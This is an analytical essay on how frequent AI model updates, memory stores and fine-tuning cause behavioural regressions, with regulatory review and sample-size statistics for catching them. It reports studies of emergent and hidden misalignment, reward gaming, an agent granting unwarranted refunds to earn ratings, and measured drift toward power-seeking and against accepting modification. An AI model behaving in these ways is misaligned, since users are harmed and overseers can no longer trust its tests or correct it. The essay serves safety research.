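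The record does help answer the objection that bundling many changes into one release hides which change caused a fault. Ten changes have 1,024 possible combinations, far too many to train and test. A company can instead apply the changes one after another, save a checkpoint after each, and release only the last. If users then report a fault that nobody had thought to test for, engineers can write a test for it and run it on the saved checkpoints. Bisection finds the change that introduced the fault in at most four runs of the test, provided the fault appeared at one step and stayed.

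With this method, a company loses some of what Cursor gains from rapid releases, because users never react to the intermediate checkpoints. The method also works only if the company builds the release in steps. If the company tests many adjustments separately and then combines them all at once, as OpenAI has done, it has no intermediate versions to search.

Long gaps between releases can also delay safety fixes. One remedy is an emergency release that contains only the fix, much as Mozilla put out minor versions of Firefox between the major ones. A provider can also change the safety classifiers around a model without retraining the model. But if a snapshot has a dangerous flaw in its weights and the provider has promised never to change them, everyone who stays on that snapshot keeps the flaw. The provider must then block the behavior from outside the model or retire the model early, which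 is presumably why OpenAI makes an exception to its notice periods for safety.

### When the law requires a new assessment

Regulators also have to decide how much a model can change before its old test results are no longer enough. Rules in the United States and Europe differ on this, and none of those described here limits how often a company may release updates.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most detailed system, though it applies only to medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs a new review before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in 2022, it can instead submit a predetermined change control plan. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying each time.

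The FDA's guidance on these plans for AI devices, finalized in December 2024, divides them into three parts. The first describes the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing the result and releasing it. For example, the maker of a program that detects strokes in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from a new scanner, and promise to release the new version only if it still detects at least 95% of strokes. The third part is an impact assessment, in which the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, compares the changed device with the original, and considers the combined effect of all the changes.

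A manufacturer could update a device quite often under such a plan, and the guidance allows both automatic and manual updates. But the manufacturer has to know in advance what will change and how to test it. That is feasible for a program with one medical purpose but would be much harder for a general chatbot, where training on users' reactions can alter behavior that nobody thought to list.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, deals with chatbots more directly. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to models that could pose large-scale risks, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is one of them. A company that signs must give regulators a report on each such model, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable.

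The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined this explanation. One of the code's examples is further training that materially changes what the model can do. If the company made the change deliberately, it must finish a new full assessment before releasing the change. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests at points chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of time or training. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, including for models that have not changed.

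The code therefore partly resolves the objection about cost, because a company can release small updates after light testing and keep the full assessment for large ones. But the company itself is the first to judge whether a change is material, and it may have only the results of the light tests to base that judgment on.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report covers facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

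SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they decide when a model has been "substantially modified" and needs a new report. The law does not define the term, so each developer can choose a test that suits its models, but can also set its own threshold. Hundreds of small updates could add up to a very different model without any of them counting as substantial, unless the developer compares each updated model with the version in its last report.

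## The case for fixed weights and learning outside them

Storing lessons from feedback as text instead of changing the weights avoids several drawbacks of retraining. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) lists the need for training infrastructure, the risk that new training will erase old abilities, and the need for new evaluation and safety testing with every update.

Storing lessons outside the weights helps attribution mainly by keeping each lesson separate. Training blends thousands of reactions into billions of weights, whereas a memory store can keep one record per lesson, with its date and the conversation it came from. If a customer service model starts offering refunds nobody asked for, an engineer can search the records for "refund", read the results and delete the bad one without changing the weights or the other records.

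Ablation also takes much less compute. To see what one record does, an engineer runs the same request with and without it. *DriftGuard* (2026) makes this comparison for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. It checks whether a memory changed the agent's next action, and then whether it changed the security or success of the whole task. If an agent reads six records before acting, an engineer can test all 64 combinations without any training. Each combination still needs several runs, because the model's answers vary.

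Updates could also be very frequent. A store can gain a lesson after every conversation, and each lesson would still have its own record.

Anthropic already offers developers a system like this. *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memories as files that developers can export and edit, with a log showing which agent and session each one came from. It credits memory with a 97% cut in first-pass errors at Rakuten, a customer, but doesn't explain how Rakuten measured this. The developer documentation page *Memory Versions* includes commands for retrieving old versions of a memory and removing sensitive text from them. The website i-SCOOP reports that old versions remain after a memory is deleted, but that all except the recent ones expire after 30 days. There is no restore command, so a developer has to fetch the old text and write it back.

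### Learning from feedback without training

Tablan and colleagues tested the method on 97 customer service tasks from the banking section of τ-bench, a public benchmark. In each task, the agent talks to a customer played by another model, looks up the bank's rules in about 700 policy documents, and uses tools that change a database. The agent succeeds if the database ends up in the right state.

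The experiment compared three conditions. In the baseline, the agent could search the policy documents but remembered nothing between conversations. In the "experience" condition, it also had a memory, and after each conversation it learned only whether it had succeeded. In the "instruction" condition, it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure.

After each conversation, the agent wrote a short rule in the form "WHEN the customer does this, THEN do that". It added a title and a question that a future agent might ask, to help the system find the rule later. If the agent had failed and didn't know the right answer, it could record only what to avoid. In later conversations, it searched the memory, read the results and decided whether a rule applied. It could not save anything during a conversation, which kept it from storing a mistake it was confident about before the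 verdict.

The agent went through four rounds, attempting every task once in each. Tablan and colleagues ran all three conditions on Mistral Large, a model with downloadable weights, and two of them on the stronger Claude Sonnet 5. They also let each model read the lessons the other had stored in the instruction condition.

| Model | What it could read from memory | Attempts that succeeded | Tasks solved at least once, of 97 |
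|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | Nothing | 6.4% | 13 |
| Mistral Large | Lessons from verdicts | 10.3% | 16 |
| Mistral Large | Lessons from corrections | 17.0% | 32 |
| Mistral Large | Sonnet's lessons | 28.9% | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Nothing | 24.8% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Lessons from corrections | 39.7% | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral's lessons | 31.4% | 46 |

The one-bit verdict raised Mistral's success rate to 1.6 times the baseline, and corrections raised it to 2.6 times. With corrections, Mistral solved 22 of the 84 tasks that it had never solved without memory. It went from 9 successes in the first round to 23 in the fourth, while the baseline barely changed. The weights stayed fixed, so the improvement must have come from the memory.

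However, the agent met the same 97 tasks four times, and the rules it wrote after corrections copied the right actions word for word, which is close to giving it an answer key. Tablan and colleagues reply that the simulated customer behaves differently each time, so the agent still has to recognize the situation, and that the rules also helped a different model. Both points are fair, but the lessons don't seem to have helped with new tasks. By the end of the first round, the store held lessons from most of the other tasks, yet first-round results were no better than the baseline. Tablan and colleagues suggest that the tasks have little in common. The experiment therefore supports using memory for recurring problems, which make up a large part of customer service, but provides little evidence about unfamiliar ones.

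The feedback in the experiment was also always correct, whereas real users sometimes give wrong feedback. Each condition ran only once, and Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory system.

### How memory changes behavior

Tablan and colleagues acknowledge that a rule general enough to help a different model can also be misapplied to a case that only looks similar. On one of their tasks, Sonnet succeeded in three of four attempts without memory and in none of four with lessons from corrections. That difference could be chance, but other studies have found that memory can make a model with fixed weights behave much worse.

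In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave a coding agent three rounds of ordinary programming tasks and let it store the strategies it worked out. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before it had any memory and 54.4% afterward. Telling it to treat memories as references rather than rules raised refusals to 66.9%. The study didn't test the agent with an equal amount of unrelated text in place of the memory, so some of the drop may come simply from giving the model more to read.

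They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service. The agent behaved safely until round 60, when its safety suddenly collapsed. The researchers found in the logs that it had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then begun to associate refunds with high ratings. *TAME* (2026) describes how, in general, a system that keeps whatever scored well will also keep unsafe or unreliable shortcuts. Cursor found the same weakness in its reward for Composer, but in the simulation the researchers could trace the change to a single conversation. When Shao and colleagues trained models' weights instead, safety declined gradually, with no single incident as the cause.

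Memory can also cause errors by combining pieces of accurate information. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that read two emails, one giving an employee £15,000 in severance and the other giving a second employee £25,000. It summarized them as a range for European staff, and when a third employee asked what to expect, it promised £20,000. In another case, an old address in memory overrode a correction in the current conversation.

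To measure how such faults build up, Al-Tawaha and colleagues gave AI office assistants a long series of routine messages and saved a copy of the memory after every 200. They asked the same 40 questions with each copy and again with no memory. They attributed a violation to memory only if the answer was safe without it and they could trace the unsafe content to a stored record. Violation rates generally rose as memory grew. In two simulated offices, the rates reached about 30% to 50% for systems that searched widely through old records, but often stayed between 10% and 20% for one that favored recent messages. The questions had already caused trouble in a pilot, so the rates would be lower in ordinary use. Rates also rose with a random set of questions.

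Even an irrelevant memory can affect an answer. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a user's personal habits would influence an agent's professional tasks. An agent that remembered that its user skims novels might choose "quick" over "comprehensive" checks before merging a large product catalog. Across eight models, such memories pushed 38% to 83% of the important settings toward worse values, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories. These are worst cases, because Dabas and colleagues refined the scenarios to produce as much drift as possible. They also found that memory systems often store a preference without its context, which makes it look like a general instruction. Something similar may have happened in the cases where memory worsened GPT-4o's flattery.

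Retrieval makes these effects harder to predict, because an agent reads only part of its memory at a time. A harmless new record can cause a regression by pushing a useful rule out of the results. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, describes a system that stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but showed the agent only six entries at a time. The right rule was available on 154 occasions but was among the six entries on only 40 of them. To reproduce a bad answer, an engineer therefore needs a copy of the whole store from that time, or at least a log of what the agent read.

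An agent that saves a lesson after every conversation can behave differently after each one, without passing a release gate. A company could instead save a dated copy of the saved lessons, run its full tests on the model and that copy together, and then release the copy. This would restore the gate but limit learning to the pace of testing. It would also work only for shared memories. If a million users each have their own memory, the company can test at most a sample of them.

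### Deleting a lesson and what came from it

Deleting a memory is also harder than deleting a file. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six memory systems with 135 spoken requests to forget something. To pass, a system had to remove the information so thoroughly that trick questions couldn't recover it, keep unrelated memories, and remain able to learn similar facts. No system passed on more than 1.5% of the requests. Several had no way to act on such a request and stored it like any other message.

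An engineer who deletes the record directly avoids that problem, but the same fact may also be in the original conversation, a list of extracted facts and a summary. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, Ohrimenko (2026) removed a fact from Microsoft Copilot's saved memories and asked it to forget the fact, but Copilot still referred to it later because it remained in the chat history. Even deleting every message that states a fact may not be enough. If a user deletes "I live in Paris", the model's later suggestions may still reveal the city.

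Ohrimenko's solution is to record which messages the model had in front of it when it wrote each answer. The set of messages to delete along with message m is then

Dep(m) = {m} ∪ Dep(m′) for every answer m′ that the model wrote with m in view

The rule then applies to each of those answers, so it also deletes answers based on other answers. It can delete far too much, since removing a message that stayed in view for a whole conversation would also remove every later answer. Ohrimenko therefore shows the model only the most relevant messages. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) also traces what came from a bad memory, but it checks whether other trusted records independently support a conclusion before undoing it.

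In *Forgetting Without Restarting*, Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026) remove unwanted information by going back to the point where it came in and redoing the later work without it. In their tests, the result was indistinguishable from that of a full reset, and the method reprocessed up to nine times less text. Deleting only the memory entry did not reduce leaks.

These methods need a record of where each memory came from, and many systems don't keep one. The memory system that Tablan and colleagues used, for example, can merge similar lessons and derive new ones that no agent wrote, so one memory may have many sources. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found that only 27 offered any kind of rollback. A newer design, *ChronoMem* (2026), logs every change to the memory and saves complete snapshots, so it can return to an earlier state without replaying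 the whole log.

### Skills that are hard to write down

Some things are hard to teach through notes. In the banking experiment, Mistral received the correct actions after every failure and still never solved 65 of the 97 tasks. Its notes were part of the problem, since it solved 51 tasks when it read Sonnet's. But knowing the rules isn't always enough. When other researchers put the necessary policy documents in the prompt, the best models they tested succeeded only about 40% of the time. With lessons from corrections, Sonnet reached 49% in its fourth round, perhaps because a correction gives the right actions and not just the rules behind them.

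Engram's *Learning in a world of notes* (2026) offers more direct evidence that notes leave something out. The company gave models a set of good notes, then trained them with reinforcement learning to use those notes. Accuracy rose by 7 to 20 percentage points without any change to the notes.

Cursor's Tab is probably another example. A note could tell it to stay silent when a programmer is unlikely to accept a suggestion, but the note wouldn't help it judge how likely that is. If feedback shows that a model behaves badly in the same way with every user, the natural place for a note is the system prompt, where edits have also caused regressions.

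### Adapters as a middle course

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a company trains while leaving the original model frozen. In the most common kind, called LoRA, engineers take a grid of weights W and add the product of two much thinner grids, B and A:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. An adapter can learn skills that are hard to put into words, and because training changes only B and A, the company can detach it later.

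If the company kept the adapter separate from the original weights, detaching it restores those weights exactly and undoes the whole update. The company can't remove one lesson this way and keep the rest, because an adapter trained on 10,000 pieces of feedback mixes them together, as ordinary training does. Removing one means training the adapter again without it. Any memories the model wrote while the adapter was attached also remain in the store after it is detached.

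Adapters can depend on one another too. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) train two adapters on users' feedback. The Generalist learns corrections that any good answer to the request would need, such as fixing a factual error. The Specialist learns optional refinements, such as when to add an analogy. The Specialist reads the Generalist's answer and either approves it or suggests a change.

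A company could detach the Specialist and get back the Generalist's own answers. But if it detached only the Generalist, the Specialist would review the original model's answers after having learned from the Generalist's. The company would have to test that combination as a new version, or detach both adapters and lose everything they had learned.

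## Whether a small training step makes a small change in behavior

The case for frequent updates depends on the assumption that a small training step has a small effect, mostly limited to the behavior it was meant to change. An engineer who sees medical advice getting worse could then skip the code formatting updates when looking for the cause. If the assumption is wrong, any recent update could be the cause, and tests of the behavior an update was meant to change can miss damage to other behaviors.

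A training step can be small because it uses few examples, changes few of the model's numbers or covers a narrow subject. Researchers have tried all three, mostly by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on a smaller set of examples.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe the best-known experiment in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained unexplained security holes. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected, but it also gave harmful answers on subjects unrelated to programming, including claims that AI should enslave humans and praise for Nazi ideology. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were harmful, compared with none from the original GPT-4o.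 After the same training, the rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment.

Training on secure code did not cause it, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for insecure code, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model learns from the intent behind the examples as well as their content. A change log that described both insecure data sets as "code with security holes" would not have shown which one was harmful.

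Training on other subjects has similar effects. Betley and colleagues report that Turner and colleagues got misalignment rates of up to 40% by training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips on extreme sports. The effect appeared even with the smallest possible LoRA adapter, which has only 8,192 trainable numbers for a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of weights. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) extended the result to wrong advice in eight fields, including law and car maintenance, and found that subtly wrong answers did slightly more harm than obviously wrong ones. This is a problem for updates based on user feedback, because users are less likely to notice a subtle error and rate it down.

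### Models that resisted

Later studies found the effect to be less general than the first results suggested. Betley and colleagues had chosen their eight questions because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. They reproduced the insecure-code result in GPT-4o, but it appeared consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. Training on bad medical advice, however, affected all 12. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also found that insecure code made four large models, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5-397B, less aligned.

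Schreiber and Goldstein offer some support for small steps. They saved checkpoints during 40 steps of training on insecure code. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the skill by step 8, after about 1,000 examples, and showed no significant misalignment. Then its alignment deteriorated sharply. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the skill. With GPT-4o, they cut the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, to 3% of its default. This removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and almost none of the skill.

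Stopping early worked less well for bad medical advice, where stopping before misalignment appeared would have kept less than 90% of what the model had learned. Betley and colleagues tracked a different model through training and also doubted that stopping early would help. The DeepSeek run also shows that it can be hard to attribute a fault to one release. If a company had released the model after every few steps, the first releases would have looked fine and a later one would have looked faulty, though all of them learned from the same data. Bisection would have found the release where the fault became visible, but the earlier releases probably contributed to it.

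The widest comparison so far is by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 data sets and measured eight kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and discrimination. Their score is the share of the available room for worsening that the training used up:

Δ = (new rate − old rate) / (1 − old rate)

If a behavior rose from 20% of answers to 60%, the score would be 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. Averaged over behaviors and data sets, Ministral-3-14B scored 0.57, Llama-3.3-70B 0.31 and Gemma-4-31B 0.08. Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.001, so it hardly changed. This may be because the adapters reached the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers. If so, a different training method might have affected it more. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once and, unlike Schreiber and Goldstein, found no clear link with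 model size.

They also found that the insecure-code versions averaged a misalignment rate of zero on the original eight questions, even though their score for discrimination had risen by 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior. A release gate that relies on a single safety score could miss such changes.

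It is also hard to predict which training data will be harmful. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes the effect as brittle and highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the data. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that the most damaging examples differ from one model to another, so a data set that was safe for one version may be unsafe for the next.

### Misbehavior that standard tests miss

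Companies rarely train on bad data alone, and mixing in good data seems to help. Betley and colleagues cite a finding that at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure before misalignment appeared. But Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Conditional misalignment* that mixing in good data can hide misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When they asked it to format its answers as a Python string, which resembled the training data, the rate was 25%. With only 20% insecure code, the rate in that format was still 22%.

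They then tried to repair models by training them on up to 10,000 good examples after the insecure code. The repaired models could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt looked like code. These results suggest that a company fixing a fault with further training, as Cursor did with its reward exploits, should also test prompts similar to the data that caused the fault.

### Harmless training that weakens refusals

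Fine-tuning on ordinary data can make a model more likely to give harmful responses. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2 on Alpaca and Dolly, public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions and measured the share of responses that received the worst possible harmfulness score. After one pass through Alpaca, that share rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Dolly had a slightly smaller effect.

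The models may have forgotten some of their safety training, or learning to be helpful may have worked against learning to refuse. Adding 250 safety examples to the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses to 21.8%, and adding 1,000 did no better. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage, so the very large batches that Cursor uses may offer some protection. Both models date from 2023, but a much newer experiment found the same weakening of safety behavior.

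### Kaplan's experiment with rising doses

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, October 2026) measures how behavior changes as the share of harmful training data rises. The experiment used two small open models. Llama 3.1 8B always answers directly, whereas Qwen3.5-9B can write out its reasoning first.

Kaplan gave every version of a model the same amount of training on the same 6,000 medical questions. Each question had a correct answer and a subtly harmful one, and only the proportion of harmful answers varied between versions. The baseline was the version trained on correct answers alone. Comparing the other versions with it separated the effect of the harmful advice from the effect of training itself.

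The main tests covered three topics other than medicine. Thirty questions, each in six wordings, tested self-interest by checking whether the model would turn down resources, access or autonomy that its task did not require. Another 30 tested whether it would accept being stopped or modified, and 35 prompts were harmful requests that it should refuse. A separate model classified the answers.

Kaplan also compared each version with itself by asking it every question twice. On self-interest, the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points, although the version had not changed. Averaged over 40 versions, the difference was 0.6 points, so neither set was consistently higher.

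The table gives the change in the share of acceptable self-interest answers, in percentage points, compared with the version trained on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training data | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | Not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | Not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

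With reasoning on, Qwen seemed unaffected until 90% of the data was harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the share of harmful data rose, although the drop at 25% was too small to be certain. Its medical advice followed the same pattern. The version trained on 75% harmful data gave harmful answers to 42% of new medical questions with reasoning off and 2% with reasoning on.

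A little reasoning hid most of the change. In a separate run at the 75% dose, self-interest answers dropped by 21 points with no reasoning and by 5 points after 256 tokens of reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots may have hidden some of the change too, but less. Measurements inside the model also showed that the training had taken effect. At the 75% dose, the reading for power-seeking had moved 71% of the way to its value at 100%. Qwen did not appear to be concealing bad intentions, since it followed misaligned reasoning with an acceptable answer in less than 2% of replies. Kaplan suggests that the training, which included no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers directly, or that reasoning lets its original safety training take over. The experiment does not show which explanation is correct.

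Equal steps in training need not produce equal steps in behavior. With reasoning on, raising the share of harmful data from zero to 75% made no detectable difference, but raising it from 75% to 90% did. A change in settings can also expose an old change in the weights. If a company shortened its model's reasoning to save time, as Anthropic did with Claude Code, answers might get worse because of training done weeks earlier. The setting would look like the whole cause, and restoring it would hide the effect of the training again.

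Training on correct advice also had side effects in the experiment. Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points, and Qwen's fell by 31 points with reasoning off. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons and the set of requests was small, but the results agree with what Qi and colleagues found.

Kaplan also put 100 harmful medical exchanges in the original Qwen's prompt instead of training on them. Self-interest answers moved by less than 1 point, although the model left 55 of 790 test questions unanswered because it ran out of room while reasoning. This somewhat supports keeping lessons outside the weights. But 100 examples are far fewer than 6,000, and Kaplan ran this test only with reasoning on, a setting that also hid most of the effects of training.

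Most doses had only one training run, and readings varied by up to 3 points between servers. That variation is too small to explain a 30-point drop, but it creates uncertainty about the exact point at which Qwen's reasoning stopped masking the change.

### Right answers that become wrong

Ordinary updates also cause negative flips, which are answers that were right before the update and wrong after it. A higher average score can hide them. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and an update fixes 80 wrong answers and breaks 50 right ones. The score rises by 3 percentage points, but 130 answers switch between right and wrong. An update that fixed 30 answers and broke none would raise the score by the same amount.

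There are two common ways to calculate the negative flip rate. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), which studied image classifiers, divides the flips by all the cases, which here gives 50/1,000, or 5%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides them by the cases the old version got right, which gives 50/700, or about 7%. The second figure is closer to what an existing user would notice, because it is the chance that something that used to work no longer does.

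Smaller updates do not necessarily cause fewer flips. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found flips in language classifiers even after the slightest changes to the training process. *MUSCLE* (2024) found that language-model updates with smaller average gains had more flips, at rates above 60% in the worst cases. For tasks such as summarizing a conversation, however, even a small drop in a continuous score can count as a flip. *MUSCLE* also compared whole generations of models, such as Llama 1 and Llama 2, which differ far more than two checkpoints made five hours apart. Still, a net gain of one correct answer in 1,000 could mean one answer fixed and none broken, or 21 fixed and 20 broken.

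Sheng and Lu examined six updates to open models. All six raised average accuracy, by between 4 and 29 points, but newer models also got some questions wrong that older ones had answered correctly. For example, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, while Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. In the five updates that stayed closest to the same model family, the older versions solved between 121 and 296 of 500 short programming problems, and the newer versions failed between 17 and 40 of those. Sheng and Lu always took the model's most likely next token, so random sampling did not cause these failures. But they generated only one answer per question, which makes it hard to tell whether a model lost a skill or the older version had been almost as likely to answer incorrectly.

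They then looked for a warning sign that an answer had flipped. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions, and comparing the two models' probabilities often helped with code, but no sign worked in every case. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. Because the old model also gets some questions wrong that the new one gets right, this produced a clear net gain, of 1.8 points, in only one of the three cases they highlight.

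### Training a model to keep its old answers

Developers can reduce flips by using the old model when training the new one. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* sets the goal of making the new model as accurate as possible while keeping the flip rate below a chosen level. It approximates this with distillation, which trains the new model partly to imitate the old model's outputs. Combining the predictions of several models also reduces flips, but running them all takes more compute.

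Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, use a simpler method. They train the new model as usual and then blend its weights with the old ones:

W = αW_old + (1 − α)W_new

If α is 0.3, each weight moves 70% of the way from its old value to its new one. In tests on classification tasks, blending reduced flips while keeping the accuracy gain, and the blended model takes no more compute to run. *MUSCLE* instead trains a compatibility adapter, which lowered flip rates while mostly keeping the improvements, especially when the two versions performed about equally well.

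More recent work extends the idea to other kinds of change. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) protects the margin by which an image classifier scores the right answer above the others, so that small shifts are less likely to change the answer. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) limits how many correct answers a model loses when it is trained to decline questions it can't answer. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures flips that occur when a company replaces the search component that finds documents for a model. These flips can occur even when the model's weights stay fixed.

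All of these methods rely on knowing which answers are right. That works for multiple-choice questions and for code with tests, but much less well for tone or flattery. A model trained to imitate its predecessor may also keep faults that the update was meant to remove.

### From experiments to ordinary updates

The most dramatic results come from data that researchers deliberately made harmful. Feedback from real users contains mostly harmless examples and some bad ones, and companies add safety training and run tests before release. Dubiński and colleagues call their setup small-scale and artificial, but they argue that real training also dilutes bad examples with good ones and could hide misbehavior in the same way.

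The training method differs too. Most of these experiments taught models to copy written answers, whereas Cursor uses reinforcement learning on the model's own responses. Dubiński and colleagues found that training on a model's own outputs generally led to less hidden misalignment, but still some. The closest evidence to a production update may be a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which Kaplan describes. A model that learned to cheat on its rewards in real coding environments became misaligned on six evaluations, including one for sabotage. Composer also learned to game its reward, but that alone does not show its behavior got worse elsewhere.

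The studies of negative flips use real updates, but those updates were months apart and combined many changes. None of the experiments measures a long series of small production updates, so the typical side effect of a single five-hour step is unknown. A company that saves its checkpoints could measure it by running one broad set of tests on several weeks of consecutive versions, with reasoning on and off, and counting the flips between each version and the next.

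## How long it takes to notice a regression

A company that updates its model every few hours needs to notice a bad update almost as quickly. But a model's answers vary from run to run, so the company has to collect enough answers from the old and new versions to tell a real decline from random variation. How long that takes depends mostly on how small a decline it wants to catch.

### How many answers a comparison needs

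Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a model test as an experiment and gives a general formula for how large it should be. When the two versions answer separate sets of requests and every answer is either acceptable or not, the formula becomes

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of answers the company needs from each version, p₁ is the old version's success rate and p₂ is the new version's. The terms p(1 − p) measure how much individual answers vary. The significance level, α, is the chance of a false alarm when the two versions are equally good. The chance of missing a real difference of p₁ − p₂ is β, so the chance of catching it, called the test's power, is 1 − β. The two z values express these chances in standard errors. A standard error is the typical amount by which chance alone shifts the measured difference. Researchers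 usually accept 5% significance and 80% power, which makes the z values 1.96 and 0.84 and the square of their sum 7.85.

If the success rate falls from 80% to 77%, then

n = 7.85 × (0.1600 + 0.1771) / 0.03² ≈ 2,940

Kaplan asks how to tell whether a rise in misaligned answers from 0.4% to 0.9% is real. By the same formula, detecting that rise takes about 4,050 answers from each version. Although the rate more than doubles, those samples would contain only about 16 misaligned answers from the old version and 36 from the new one.

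The table shows the formula's results for a hypothetical canary release in which the new and old versions each produce 1,000 rated answers a day.

| Change | Answers from each version | Time needed | Further releases in that time, at one every five hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success falls from 80% to 70% | 290 | 7 hours | 1 |
| Success falls from 80% to 77% | 2,940 | 3 days | 14 |
| A fault rises from 0.4% to 0.9% | 4,050 | 4 days | 19 |
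| Success falls from 80% to 79% | 25,600 | 26 days | 123 |

At Cursor's pace for Composer, about 14 more versions would go out before the company could reliably detect a 3-point fall. If each version replaced the last one in the canary, each would collect about 208 ratings in its five hours, enough to detect a fall from 80% to about 68% but not a much smaller one.

The company can notice a regression sooner by measuring the old version's success rate very precisely, since most users are still on that version. It then needs only about 1,540 answers from the canary, which takes a day and a half. It can also send more users to the new version, but then more people get bad answers if something is wrong. A very popular product such as Cursor's Tab could notice a regression faster, because even a small canary could collect thousands of reactions within minutes. Rare faults and faults that affect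 only a few users would still take longer to notice.

### Asking both versions the same questions

Some questions are harder than others, and this adds noise when each version gets different ones. If both versions answer the same questions, much of that noise cancels out. What matters then is how often the versions disagree. If d is the share of questions that exactly one version gets right, and δ is the difference between their success rates, the number of questions is

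n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

Suppose an update breaks 9% of the answers and fixes 6%, so the two versions disagree on 15% of questions. The net fall is 3 points, and the company needs about 1,300 questions to detect it, less than half of 2,940. If the update broke 4% and fixed 1%, the fall would be the same, but about 430 questions would be enough. This favors small updates, provided they change fewer answers.

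*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) analyzed real data from 40 comparisons between open models. Using the same questions for both models cut the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15. Even so, 11 of the 40 comparisons had too few questions to reliably detect a difference of the size they showed, including every comparison in which the models were within 2 points of each other.

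Asking each question several times also helps, up to a point. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the noise in a model's answers from the noise that comes from the choice of questions, and repetition reduces only the first. In one of Miller's examples, asking each of a test's 198 questions 10 times instead of once lowers the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier answers, because that changes the behavior the test is supposed to measure.

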